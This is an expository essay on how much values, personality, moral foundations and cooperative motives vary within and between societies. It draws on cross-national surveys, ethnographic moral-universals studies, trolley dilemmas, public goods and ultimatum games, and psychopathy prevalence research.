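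The fraction of people who have the exact ranking must be tiny, since ten values can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders. Even if 70 percent of people had each neighboring pair in the usual order, and the pairs were independent, only about 4 percent would have all nine that way. It is more useful to measure how close people come to the ranking. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) develops a score for how closely a person's beliefs, values and personality match the average profile of their society, starting from the idea that members of a culture share it to different degrees.

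Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the ranking also allows for individual differences. They think benevolence comes first because groups, especially families, depend on cooperation, so parents and others everywhere encourage children to be helpful, honest and loyal. They think power comes last on average partly because pursuing it can threaten that cooperation. If they are right, every society encourages its members to adopt a similar ranking, but some people will respond to this more than others. Given the consensus that Fischer and Schwartz found, it is reasonable to guess that a stranger cares about the people close to them, but much riskier to guess that they care about those people more than about their independence.

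### Religion and social norms

Values and personality may have low between-society shares partly because psychologists have studied the wrong things. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”*, gave students 281 questions from a wide range of questionnaires, and analyzed the answers from 30 countries. The average between-country share was 12 percent, but it varied a lot by subject:

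| Subject of the questions | Average between-country share |
|---|---|
| Religious belief and practice | 34% |
| Ethnic nationalism | 23% |
| Everyday social norms | 22% |
| Family roles and obligations | 16% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 8% |
| Personality | 7% |

The highest shares, both 39 percent, were for how often people prayed or studied scripture in private and how often they attended religious meetings. Knowing a student's country reduces the typical error in guessing either answer by about 22 percent, compared with 4 percent for an average personality question.

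The figure for social norms is harder to interpret because those questions asked students to describe their society, for example whether mothers there sleep in the same bed as their young children. We should expect students describing the same country to agree more than they would about themselves. This format can't fully explain the figure, since questions about how strictly a country enforces its norms had the same format and a share of only 7 percent. The questions about religious practice are better evidence that individuals in different countries differ, because they asked about the students' own lives.

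Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, found a similar pattern in the World Values Survey, which uses representative samples instead of students. They analyzed 243 questions answered by 87,882 people in 59 countries. Differences between countries accounted for an average of 31 percent of the variation in attitudes to sexuality and 26 percent in religion, but only 13 percent in economic views and 9 percent in views on science and technology. The importance of family varied very little between countries. No question in the survey had more than 50 percent of its variation between countries.

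All of these studies use countries as stand-ins for societies. Palikot and colleagues also grouped people by town, region and broad cultural zone, and mostly the same topics showed high and low shares of variation between groups. But large surveys hardly reach peoples like the Northern Aché, who differ from the citizens of modern states in ways that modern states rarely differ from each other. A sample more like Murdock and White's, with measurements of individuals, might put a larger share of the variation between societies.

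### Problems with the measurements

People may rate themselves against their neighbors. A man who is about as generous as his neighbors may call himself "fairly generous" whether his village is very generous or stingy. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect, and it makes societies look more alike than they are. Suppose differences between societies account for 20 percent of the true variance in a trait, and people's self-ratings reflect only half of the gap between their society's average and the world's. The variance of society averages then falls to a quarter of its true value, from 0.2 to 0.05, while the variance within societies stays at 0.8. The measured share is therefore 0.05/0.85, or about 6 percent.

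The results of Falk and colleagues fit this worry. Some of their measures relied heavily on choices about specific amounts of money or gifts, which leave less room for comparison with the neighbors, while others relied entirely on ratings:

| Preference | Weight of specific choices in the measure | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 71% | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 64% | 12.3% |
| Returning favors | 52% | 12.0% |
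| Risk-taking | 47% | 9.0% |
| Trust | 0% | 8.2% |
| Punishing unfairness | 0% | 7.0% |

The share of variance between countries was larger for measures that relied more on specific choices. Six traits are too few to prove much, and patience may vary more between countries than trust does. Saucier and colleagues saw a similar hint, since the two questions with the highest shares were the only ones that asked people how often they did something. But other questions about religion, answered on ordinary rating scales, also had high shares. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the reference-group effect didn't explain their results for values. The effect has probably made some shares too small, but most of the variance was within countries even for patience, where specific choices had the most weight.

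Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the question, such as agreeing with most statements or choosing the ends of the scale. If people in one country agree more readily than people in another, whatever the statement, the between-country share will usually be too large. Saucier and colleagues checked this by adjusting each person's answers so that everyone had the same average and spread. The average share fell from 12 to 10 percent, and the share for religion fell from 34 to 26 percent. They think this adjustment goes too far, because some people really agree with more statements than others.

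Measurement error matters more. When someone misreads a question or answers carelessly, the mistake counts as a difference between individuals. Such mistakes mostly cancel out in the average of 1,000 people, so they add to the variance within countries and hardly at all to the variance between them. If 30 percent of the total variance is noise, a measured share of 10 percent becomes

0.10 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14

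or about 14 percent. The noise could well be greater than that. Falk and colleagues note that when people answer a single question of this kind twice, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. If the combined measures were no more reliable than that, the share for patience would rise from 13.5 percent to somewhere between 23 and 27 percent. They are still confident that the between-country share of these preferences is no more than half.

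With the same 30 percent correction for every subject, the estimates look like this:

| Subject | Reported share | Share if 30% of the variance is noise |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7% | 10% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 8% | 11% |
| Economic preferences and trust | 7–14% | 10–19% |
| Family roles and obligations | 16% | 23% |
| Attitudes to sexuality | 31% | 44% |
| Religion | 26–34% | 37–49% |

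Personality, general values and economic preferences therefore vary mostly within societies, and this would remain true if the noise were somewhat greater. For religion and sexuality, the differences between societies may be nearly as large as those within them, so someone's country is a useful but unreliable clue. None of these subjects clearly varies more between societies than within them. The traits that do are probably conventions that work only when people share them, such as language or which side of the road to drive on.

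## Moral universals and the moral judgments of individuals

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) provides the best evidence for moral universals. The study searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for attitudes to seven kinds of behavior, to test morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to problems people face whenever they live together. For example, two people who want the same field can avoid a fight by dividing it, leaving it to whoever had it first, or having the weaker one back down. The theory therefore predicts that people everywhere will approve of fairness, respect for property and deference to superiors. It also predicts approval of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and being brave.

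The 60 societies are a random sample, spread across the world's regions, from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of well-described peoples. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Coders read each paragraph and decided whether it showed that people considered any of the seven behaviors morally good or bad. Most paragraphs showed neither, but 761 yielded 962 observations, and in 961 of those people considered the behavior good.

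| Behavior | Favorable observations | Societies where coders found it (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping relatives | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |

The one exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer wrote that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated by anyone. In seven other paragraphs about Chuuk, people approved of respecting property.

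This is strong evidence about societies, but it is patchier than 961 out of 962 suggests. No society condemned any of the seven behaviors, but the coders found only 4.4 of them in the average society, and they found fairness in just nine societies. If a quarter of the world's societies did not approve of something, it would still not be very surprising for nine randomly chosen societies to all approve of it. Most of the gaps probably come from thin records, since the coders found more of the seven in better-documented societies. The coding rules also leaned towards approval, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a sign that people thought it good.

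Each observation is a reading of one paragraph about a whole people, and Curry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how strongly different members of a society held these values. Their results are therefore about universals at the level of societies. Curry went well beyond these results in an interview for Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

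The psychologist Paul Bloom brought up individual exceptions in a comment published with the paper. He has utilitarian friends who think that family ties carry no special moral weight, and he mentions communities of anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for such cases and found none, which suggested to them that these people are outliers. They probably are, but this survey can't show it, because an ethnographer describing Bloom's hometown would write that people there look after their families and wouldn't mention his friends.

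People can also agree that something is good and still disagree about a particular case. Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a shared sum. The player who had worked more thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other thought an equal split was. Both approve of fairness, so a coder would record them the same way.

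*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each kind of behavior, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The counts again suggested that most of the seven values exist in most societies. But the method is crude. When Alfano and colleagues checked it against the hand-coded paragraphs, the program flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, and the human coders had found family values in only 110 of those. The program was right about 80 percent of the time, but one that never flagged anything would have been right 94 percent of the time. Alfano and colleagues argue that errors should be about as common in the added societies as in the original 60, so the values are probably about as widespread there. That seems reasonable, but relying on this assumption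 makes the new evidence much weaker than one would expect from a survey of 256 societies.

When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found more apparent exceptions, including admiration for daring thieves among Bedouin, Greeks and Pashtuns. They think these are cases where one value, bravery, outweighs another. A passage about the !Kung San of southern Africa is more relevant to individuals. The ethnographer writes that the !Kung attach no value to fighting, and that violent-tempered or proud men are misfits among them. So some !Kung men didn't fit their society's values, and we know about them only because they stood out enough for the ethnographer to mention them.

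### What moral foundations theory claims

Moral foundations theory starts from the individual mind. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) proposed that evolution has prepared people to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at certain patterns of events. To find these patterns, they compared five works: two about what is universal, two about how cultures differ, and one about other primates. They listed the situations that each author said people or chimpanzees react to, and counted how many authors mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five works. Haidt and Joseph added purity, based on research into disgust, and named loyalty to one's group as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. One of the five works was Brown's *Human Universals*, so the theory's foundations come partly from older lists of society-level universals.

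People can be prepared to learn something without knowing it from birth. They are born with few fears, for example, but they learn to fear snakes easily and flowers hardly at all. Haidt and Joseph think morality works in a similar way. A child who hears a story about a bully already feels sympathy for the victim. Adults can teach kindness by building on that sympathy, which they couldn't create from nothing.

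Culture then shapes much of morality. On this account, disgust evolved to keep people away from things like corpses, excrement and parasites, and many cultures have extended it into rules about food, sex and bathing. Cultures also rely more on some foundations than on others, and can base the same virtue on different ones. Honor, for instance, can mean integrity, which Haidt and Joseph link to reciprocity, or chastity, which they link to purity. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) call the innate part a "first draft" of the moral mind.

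Moral foundations theory holds that everyone has the foundations, but not that everyone gives them the same weight. In Norenzayan and Heine's terms, a foundation is an existential universal, though even this may be too strong. According to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), the theory's founders require a foundation to be culturally widespread but not necessarily universal.

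Much of the research has used moral foundations theory to explain disagreement within one country. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) argue that conservatives have many moral concerns based on loyalty, authority and purity that liberals don't recognize as moral. If they are right, two neighbors can share all five foundations and still disagree about which questions are moral.

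### Whether the questionnaire works everywhere

Psychologists developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure how much weight people give each foundation. Respondents rate how relevant various concerns are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One such concern is whether some people were treated differently from others. Respondents also rate how much they agree with statements like "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

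Comparing scores across countries makes sense only if the questions work the same way in each. The same questions have to group together, and each has to be about as strongly related to the moral foundation it is meant to measure. People who care equally about loyalty should also give the same answers on average, wherever they live, so differences in response style between countries can distort a comparison of averages.

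Atari and colleagues cite a discouraging test of the 20-question version on data from Saucier and colleagues' survey of students. The researchers divided 27 countries into three sets of nine. In every country in the first set, the five-factor model produced a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. A correlation can't exceed 1, so this usually means a model has more factors than the data can support. When the researchers regrouped the questions to fit the data, only 10 of the 20 were most closely tied to the foundation they were written for. The regrouped model ran properly in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine.

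The short questionnaire and the fixed order of the questions may be partly to blame. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reported a more favorable result with the short version in 30 societies. It found support for five factors, although the questions related to them differently in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures.

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire with 36 questions that divides fairness into equality, the wish for people to have similar amounts, and proportionality, the wish for people to get what they have earned. They gave it to 3,902 adults in 19 countries, including Egypt, Japan, Kenya and Peru. The questions fell into the same six groups everywhere. The researchers accepted a foundation for comparing averages if no more than 25 percent of the relevant statistical values differed between countries. Care passed easily with about 5 percent, loyalty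 just passed, and purity failed with about 40 percent. The least consistent purity question was whether people should treat the human body like a temple.

A questionnaire can measure most of the proposed foundations in a broadly similar way in many countries, though researchers first had to rewrite it and split one foundation in two. The relationships among the foundations vary more between countries. In the United States, people's scores for care and equality form one cluster and the other four form another, a pattern that fits the division between the political left and right. Of the other 19 countries, only Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters. Peru had a different pair, and the remaining 16 countries each had a single cluster.

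### How much people differ in their moral concerns

Atari and colleagues report each country's averages and standard deviations, which are enough for a rough estimate of the between-society shares. Scores run from 1 (the statements don't describe the person at all) to 5.

| Foundation | Lowest and highest country averages | Typical standard deviation within a country | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
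| Equality | 2.3 (Japan), 3.6 (Egypt) | 0.9 | 10% |
| Care | 3.0 (Japan), 4.4 (Egypt) | 0.7 | 14% |
| Proportionality | 3.1 (Japan), 4.4 (Egypt) | 0.7 | 15% |
| Authority | 2.7 (Japan), 4.2 (Nigeria) | 0.7 | 18% |
| Loyalty | 2.7 (Japan), 4.4 (Egypt) | 0.8 | 19% |
| Purity | 2.5 (Ireland), 4.2 (Egypt) | 0.8 | 31% |

Japan has the lowest average on every foundation except purity, which seems to reflect Japanese respondents' habit of avoiding the top of the scale more than a lack of concern about nearly every foundation. Without Japan, the share of variation that lies between countries falls to about 8 percent for both care and authority. Most moral concerns therefore vary mainly within countries, much as general values and economic preferences do.

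Purity scores, like religion, vary more between countries, and the two are closely related. The average purity score was 3.9 among Muslims, 3.2 among Christians and 2.5 among people with no religion. But even for purity, more than two-thirds of the variance is within countries. New Zealanders' scores, for example, have a standard deviation of almost one point on a scale only four points long.

Some people barely endorse certain foundations. If scores in Ireland follow a bell curve, about one Irish adult in seven scores below 1.5 for purity, while fewer than one in a thousand score that low for care. In *Above and Below Left–Right* (2009), Haidt, Graham and Joseph grouped Americans by their scores on all five foundations together. One group, whom they called secular liberals, scored high on care and fairness and low on the other three. Another, whom they called libertarians, scored fairly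 low on all five.

A person who scores low on a moral foundation one day may score closer to average on another. When Graham and colleagues retested students after about five weeks for a 2011 paper, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.7 for four of the five foundations and 0.82 for purity. With a correlation of 0.7, people in the bottom tenth on the first test, who average about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, would average about 1.2 below it on the second. Extreme profiles are therefore partly noise, though purity scores seem to be the most reliable.

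Twin studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether differences in people's moral foundations scores are heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, found little evidence that the scores were heritable, and found that individuals' scores changed a good deal over time. Zakharin and Bates (2023), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, used two samples totaling 2,020 twins and estimated a heritability of 49 percent for what care and fairness have in common, and 66 percent for what loyalty, authority and purity have in common.

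Part of the disagreement probably comes from the method. Zakharin and Bates estimated the heritability of the factors behind the answers, which removes much of the random error. If half the variance in a raw score is noise, a true heritability of 0.5 will look like 0.25. With 300 pairs of each kind of twin, the margin of error would be about 0.3 either way, so a researcher could easily conclude there was no genetic influence. Some inherited influence is therefore more likely than none, but the 66 percent figure applies to an estimated common factor, not to a single person's score for purity.

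Neither result shows whether the foundations are universal. Smith and colleagues treated heritability as something the theory predicts, but a first draft that was identical in everyone would have almost no heritability, like the number of fingers. The twin studies can help explain why people weight the foundations differently.

### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

Questionnaires ask about general concerns, while dilemmas ask for a verdict on a particular act. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, collected answers to three versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one:

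| Version | How the one person dies | Average approval across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Someone diverts the trolley onto a side track where one person is standing | 81% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, but the one person's body stops the trolley | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes a person off a bridge into the trolley's path | 51% |

In all 42 countries, approval of the sacrifice was highest in the switch dilemma and lowest in the footbridge dilemma. The participants had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas, so they don't represent their countries well, but that doesn't help explain why the order was the same everywhere. Awad and colleagues think this shared order reflects basic features of human thought more than cultural norms. The level of approval did vary, and was lower in countries where it is hard to leave old relationships and form new ones,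 perhaps because refusing to sacrifice anyone shows that you are a trustworthy friend.

The order is universal and about as regular as any finding in social psychology, but it is little help in predicting a given person's verdict. Using it to guess what a stranger thinks about pushing someone off a footbridge would be about as accurate as chance.

The order doesn't describe most people's verdicts either. Suppose the same people judged both the switch and the footbridge at the average rates, with 81 percent approving of the switch and 51 percent approving of the push. Someone who follows the universal order approves of the switch and rejects the push. At most 49 percent of people can have done that, because only 49 percent rejected the push. The share could be as low as 30 percent, the gap between 81 and 51, if nobody gave the reverse pattern. So the pattern that holds in all 42 countries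 may hold for fewer than a third of individuals.

Yes-or-no answers could obscure a more common pattern. Someone who approves of both acts may still feel that the push is worse, and so may someone who rejects both. If nearly everyone feels this, the feeling could be close to a person-level universal, with people differing mainly in how bad an act has to be before they reject it. Approval rates for whole countries can't show whether this is true, so researchers would need to have each person rate several dilemmas of each kind, then apply a test like Haaf and Rouder's to see whether anyone's ratings truly go the other way.

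### A person indifferent to purity

An adult might score 1 on every purity question and say that an act can't be wrong if it harms no one. This person might lack the purity foundation, have it but give it almost no weight, or care about purity in ways that the questionnaire doesn't measure.

The questionnaire is the easiest thing to check. In Atari and colleagues' version, the two questions most closely tied to the purity score are about chastity and admiring people who stay virgins until marriage. Someone could reject both and still be outraged if a stranger urinated on a grave or served human flesh at a dinner party with the dead donor's consent. Researchers could ask about many such acts, choosing ones that involve as little religion and sex as possible. If a person with a low purity score condemned these acts while agreeing that nobody was harmed, the questionnaire would have failed to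 measure their concern for purity.

If the person condemned none of them, the next step would be to look at their immediate reactions. Haidt and Joseph report that American college students feel flashes of disgust and disapproval that they struggle to justify when they hear stories about eating one's dead pet dog or about harmless cannibalism. They take this as evidence that the students have the purity foundation but live in a culture that no longer builds a morality on it. On that reading, the students have the same first draft as a devout Hindu or Muslim, but purity carries little weight in their considered judgments. An adult who feels such a flash and overrules it would be a similar case.

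Someone who feels no flash of disapproval is harder to classify. They may be disgusted by rotten meat and excrement, as most people are, but have no tendency to disapprove of people who break taboos. Whether they lack a foundation depends on whether the foundation is disgust itself or the readiness to turn disgust into moral disapproval. If it is disgust, almost everyone has it, but having it implies very little about a person's morality. The claim that everyone has the readiness to moralize is more interesting, but there is much less evidence for it. Haidt and Joseph compare the foundations to the kinds of taste receptor on the tongue. This comparison allows for exceptions, because some people inherit a receptor that barely responds to certain bitter chemicals.

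Morality-as-cooperation offers another answer, which is that purity is not a moral foundation, so no one can lack it. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust, but Curry and colleagues do predict that people moralize disgust only when doing so helps solve a problem of cooperation, such as keeping others from spreading disease. An adult who condemns someone for coughing on strangers but not for eating a dead pet would fit this theory.

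Researchers could test the two theories against each other by comparing people's reactions to disgusting acts that endanger others and disgusting acts that endanger no one, and counting how many people condemn only the first kind. If most people who score low on purity still quickly disapproved of the harmless acts, the best explanation would be that they give purity little weight. A separate cluster at zero in the distribution of true reactions would be much better evidence that some people lack the foundation altogether. A smooth spread down to zero would leave the question open, because a very low weight and a missing foundation would then produce the same behavior.

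No test on an adult can show what that person was prepared to learn as a child. Someone raised in a secular home might have developed strong purity concerns in a devout one, just as a Northern Aché man who has never danced might have danced if he had grown up among the Southern Aché. The best evidence would come from people who grew up in strict purity cultures but never felt that the rules were morally binding, ideally people whose siblings did absorb them. A few such people wouldn't refute moral foundations theory, which allows that foundations may not be fully universal, but they would show that the innate first draft differs from person to person.

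Purity scores vary continuously and rise steeply with religion, so for now the most likely explanation for most people who seem indifferent to purity is that they give it little weight, not that they lack the foundation. The distinction matters little in practice, because in either case it would be wrong to infer that they care about purity from the fact that every society has purity rules.

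## Social motives and the people in whom they are weak or absent

People can tell a researcher that fairness matters without sacrificing anything, so their moral judgments are a poor guide to what they will give up for one another, which depends on their motives. A social instinct is an innate motive directed at other people, such as concern for their pain or a wish for their approval. Some AI researchers hope to copy such instincts into machines, but it isn't obvious that every person has them.

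Behavior alone doesn't show which motives a person has. Three hunters might all share their meat, one because he pities a hungry neighbor, one because he wants people to think well of him, and one because he fears what they will do if he refuses. An ethnographer would record the same custom for all three. Economists try to separate the motives with games played for real money, in which they can remove one reason for sharing at a time.

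### Sharing in 15 small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second player. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. University students most often offer half, and they reject offers of 20 percent about half the time. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

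*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports on 564 pairs of people who played the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Each person played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, whose families are almost entirely self-sufficient, to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews. Proposers did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any of the societies.

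Pure self-interest better described the people receiving the offers, who accepted nearly every offer in about half the societies. The Tsimane rejected none of 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30 percent or less. But the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, rejected 43 percent of offers of 20 percent or less, and the Au and Gnau of New Guinea rejected offers of more than half about as readily as low ones.

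A high offer isn't necessarily generous, because a proposer who expects people to reject low offers has a selfish reason to make high ones. In every society where Henrich and colleagues could estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most, the average offer was higher than that, though the difference was clear in only about half of them. Even then, proposers may have offered more out of caution, since they didn't know how likely a rejection was.

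In the dictator game, the second player has to take whatever the first one gives, so the first has no rejection to fear. The Hadza gave 20 percent on average, the Orma of Kenya 31 percent and the Tsimane 32 percent. These amounts were between 60 and 86 percent of what the same peoples offered in the ultimatum game, and few or no players kept all the money. Fear of rejection therefore seems to explain only part of the sharing. But players in such games are usually anonymous to each other and not to the experimenter, so some may have given money to impress the experimenter.

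Differences between societies accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in individual ultimatum offers, close to the between-country share that Falk and colleagues found for altruism. The other 88 percent includes real differences among people in the same society and the noise in a single decision. Sex, age, education and relative wealth did not consistently predict how much people offered.

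Averages can be especially misleading in public goods games. In the usual version, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by 50 percent or doubles it, then divides it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by contributing nothing.

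| Players | Average contribution | Gave nothing | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 University of Michigan students | 43% | 33% | 26% |
| 21 Machiguenga (Peru) | 22% | 38% | 0% |
| 12 Mapuche (Chile) | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 134 Tsimane (Bolivia) | 54% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 24 Orma (Kenya) | 58% | 0% | 25% |
| 64 Aché (Paraguay) | 65% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The Michigan students gave more on average than the Mapuche, but a third of the students gave nothing, while every Mapuche participant gave something. Some of these samples are very small, and the rules varied slightly from place to place. Still, a society's average contribution is a poor guide to how many of its members contribute nothing.

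### Conditional cooperators and free riders

A player who contributes nothing may be selfish, or may just expect everyone else to contribute nothing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these possibilities with a technique called the strategy method. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, which they later exchanged for cash. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute if the other three contributed 0 tokens on average, or 1, or 2, and so on up to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group, whose contribution came from their table, so the answers could cost real money. Each player earned

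payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four

Contributing a token therefore cost a player 0.6 tokens and gave the other three a total of 1.2. A student who cared only about money would have written zero in all 21 rows of the table.

Thirteen of the 44 students, or 30 percent, did that, and Fischbacher and colleagues called them free riders. Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 14 percent raised their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, then lowered them again. The average of all the tables looked like a conditional cooperator's table, although only half the students fit that description.

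Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others did. When people with these preferences play repeatedly, contributions tend to shrink each round, and in most such experiments they do fall towards zero. Someone who saw only the final round might conclude that everyone in the group was selfish, although perhaps half would have kept contributing if the others had.

Later experiments have found the same types in different proportions. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined data on more than 7,000 people from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people contributed a fixed amount above the minimum regardless of what others did. *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) classified 55 percent of participants as conditional cooperators and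 23 percent as free riders. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni found about as many conditional cooperators as Fischbacher and colleagues had in Switzerland, but a different mix of the other types.

The shares of conditional cooperators and free riders also depend on how the types are defined. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports a Hungarian survey of 265 people, mostly university students. By the original rules, 80 percent were conditional cooperators and 7 percent were free riders. No payment depended on their answers, which makes generosity easy. The paper argues that someone who consistently gives less than the others shouldn't count as a cooperator. Under its stricter rules, about 24 percent of the same people were free riders of some kind.

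It is tempting to read conditional cooperation as sympathy, but a little algebra suggests otherwise. Suppose a player in the Zurich game values a token for a stranger at a fraction *a* of a token for themselves. Contributing a token is worthwhile for them if

1.2a > 0.6, or a > 0.5

This condition doesn't depend on what the others contribute, so someone with no other motive would contribute everything if *a* were above one half and nothing if it were below. Almost nobody contributes everything regardless of what the others do, so most people's sympathy for anonymous strangers is probably too weak to make them contribute in this game. Conditional cooperators must have some further motive, such as a sense of fairness or a wish to repay kindness.

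Some of them may also have misunderstood the game. In two small experiments, people played with computers, which can't benefit from a contribution, and the proportions of each type were about the same as with human partners. But confusion can't explain every case. In another experiment, the rules were changed, and most of the people who had matched the others' contributions token for token kept doing so only when it still left the whole group better off, so they seem to have understood the incentives.

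### Types of concern for others

Public goods games mix several motives. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The many Faces of Human Sociality*, tried to measure them separately by having people make many choices about how to divide money between themselves and another player. Their statistical model estimates how much weight a person puts on the other player's earnings when that player is richer or poorer, and after that player has been kind or unkind. It then sorts people into types without specifying the types in advance.

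The model sorted the participants into three types. Roughly 40 percent were strongly altruistic and valued the other player's earnings even when they themselves had less. About half were moderately altruistic, with the same kind of concern but much less of it. The remaining 10 percent or so hated being behind. They would pay to reduce the earnings of a player who had more than they did, and otherwise cared mainly about their own money.

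None of the three types was purely selfish, but some participants may have been, because the model assigns each person to whichever type fits best, and a handful of selfish people might not form a type of their own. The third type also shows that a social motive need not be empathy. Someone who would pay to make a luckier stranger poorer is acting on envy, which is a social motive because it is directed at other people. *Social Preferences*, a review of the wider literature by Fehr and Charness (2025), concludes that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort and that a minority are purely self-interested.

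The types were stable over time, and Bruhin and colleagues could assign individuals to them with little ambiguity. Knowing someone's type substantially improved predictions of their behavior in other games, while separate estimates for each person added little or nothing. People of the same type may be nearly identical, or the separate estimates may have been too noisy to capture the remaining differences.

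Stable preferences don't necessarily produce the same behavior in every game. Baader, Gächter and colleagues varied how much a player could gain by not cooperating and how much this would hurt a partner who had already cooperated. People returned cooperation more often when not cooperating paid less or hurt the partner more. In a second study, each person played 64 games, and most people put a clearly positive weight on others' earnings. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation results from social preferences and incentives together and isn't a fixed trait. The same person could be a free rider in one game and cooperate in another where cooperating costs less.

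### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy are the clearest challenge to the claim that everyone has empathy. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described the condition in the 1940s as a lack of emotion behind an appearance of normality. His patients felt no remorse or shame, had shallow feelings and seemed unable to love. Yet they were often charming and intelligent, and they had no delusions. Cleckley didn't think someone had to be a criminal to have the condition. Many of these people's abilities are intact, so excluding them from "normal" adults only because they lack empathy would make the claim circular.

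Laboratory work suggests that the deficit is fairly specific to other people's suffering. In 1997, James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to prisoners while measuring changes in how much their skin sweated. Psychopathic prisoners reacted less than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures.

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 15 studies of 11,497 people to estimate how common psychopathy is outside prisons and clinics. The overall figure was 4.5 percent, but it depended heavily on the test and on the people tested:

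| Studies or people included | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Studies using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or a version of it | 1.2% |
| Studies using other measures | 5.4% |
| Adults in the community | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Workers in certain organizations | 12.9% |
| Women | 2.9% |
| Men | 7.9% |

The PCL-R is the standard test for psychopathy. A trained rater scores 20 items from an interview and the person's records, for a total between 0 and 40, and usually counts 30 or more as psychopathy. Most of the other studies used self-report questionnaires. The figure for workers comes from only three studies, with 668 people, so it is weak evidence that psychopathy is common among workers. All the studies came from Western countries.

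Some of these percentages depend partly on where researchers set the cut-off. A Belgian study counted anyone who scored above 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, that rule will select about 2 percent of the population the scale is based on, whatever those people are like. An Australian study used 65, which would select about 7 percent. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions published figures of 6, 12 and 21 percent for some groups.

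The prevalence of psychopathy is also not the same as the share of people without empathy. Each item on the PCL-R is worth up to two points, and only three of the 20 items cover lack of remorse, shallow feelings and callousness. A person with a long record of lies, impulsiveness and crime could score zero on those three and still reach 34, well above the cut-off of 30. Someone who scores the maximum on all three but lives within the law could fall far below it. The test was developed in prisons, where callous but law-abiding people would be harder to find.

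Much evidence also suggests that psychopathy is a continuum. Sanz-García and colleagues summarize research showing that psychopathic traits are closely related to the ordinary personality traits of the Big Five. Other researchers have used statistical methods to test whether scores come from two kinds of people or from one population that varies by degree, and on the whole their results also favor a continuum. If that is right, there is no natural boundary at 30 points, and the percentage of people who count as psychopaths depends on where the cutoff is set, as it would for tall people.

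### Exceptions who are not antisocial

Some autistic people are an exception to the usual pattern in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of autistic children and adults offered nothing, which is close to what the theory of pure self-interest predicts. These players probably had trouble imagining how the other person would react, rather than being selfish. Offering nothing is a poor way to make money, because the other player loses nothing by rejecting the offer.

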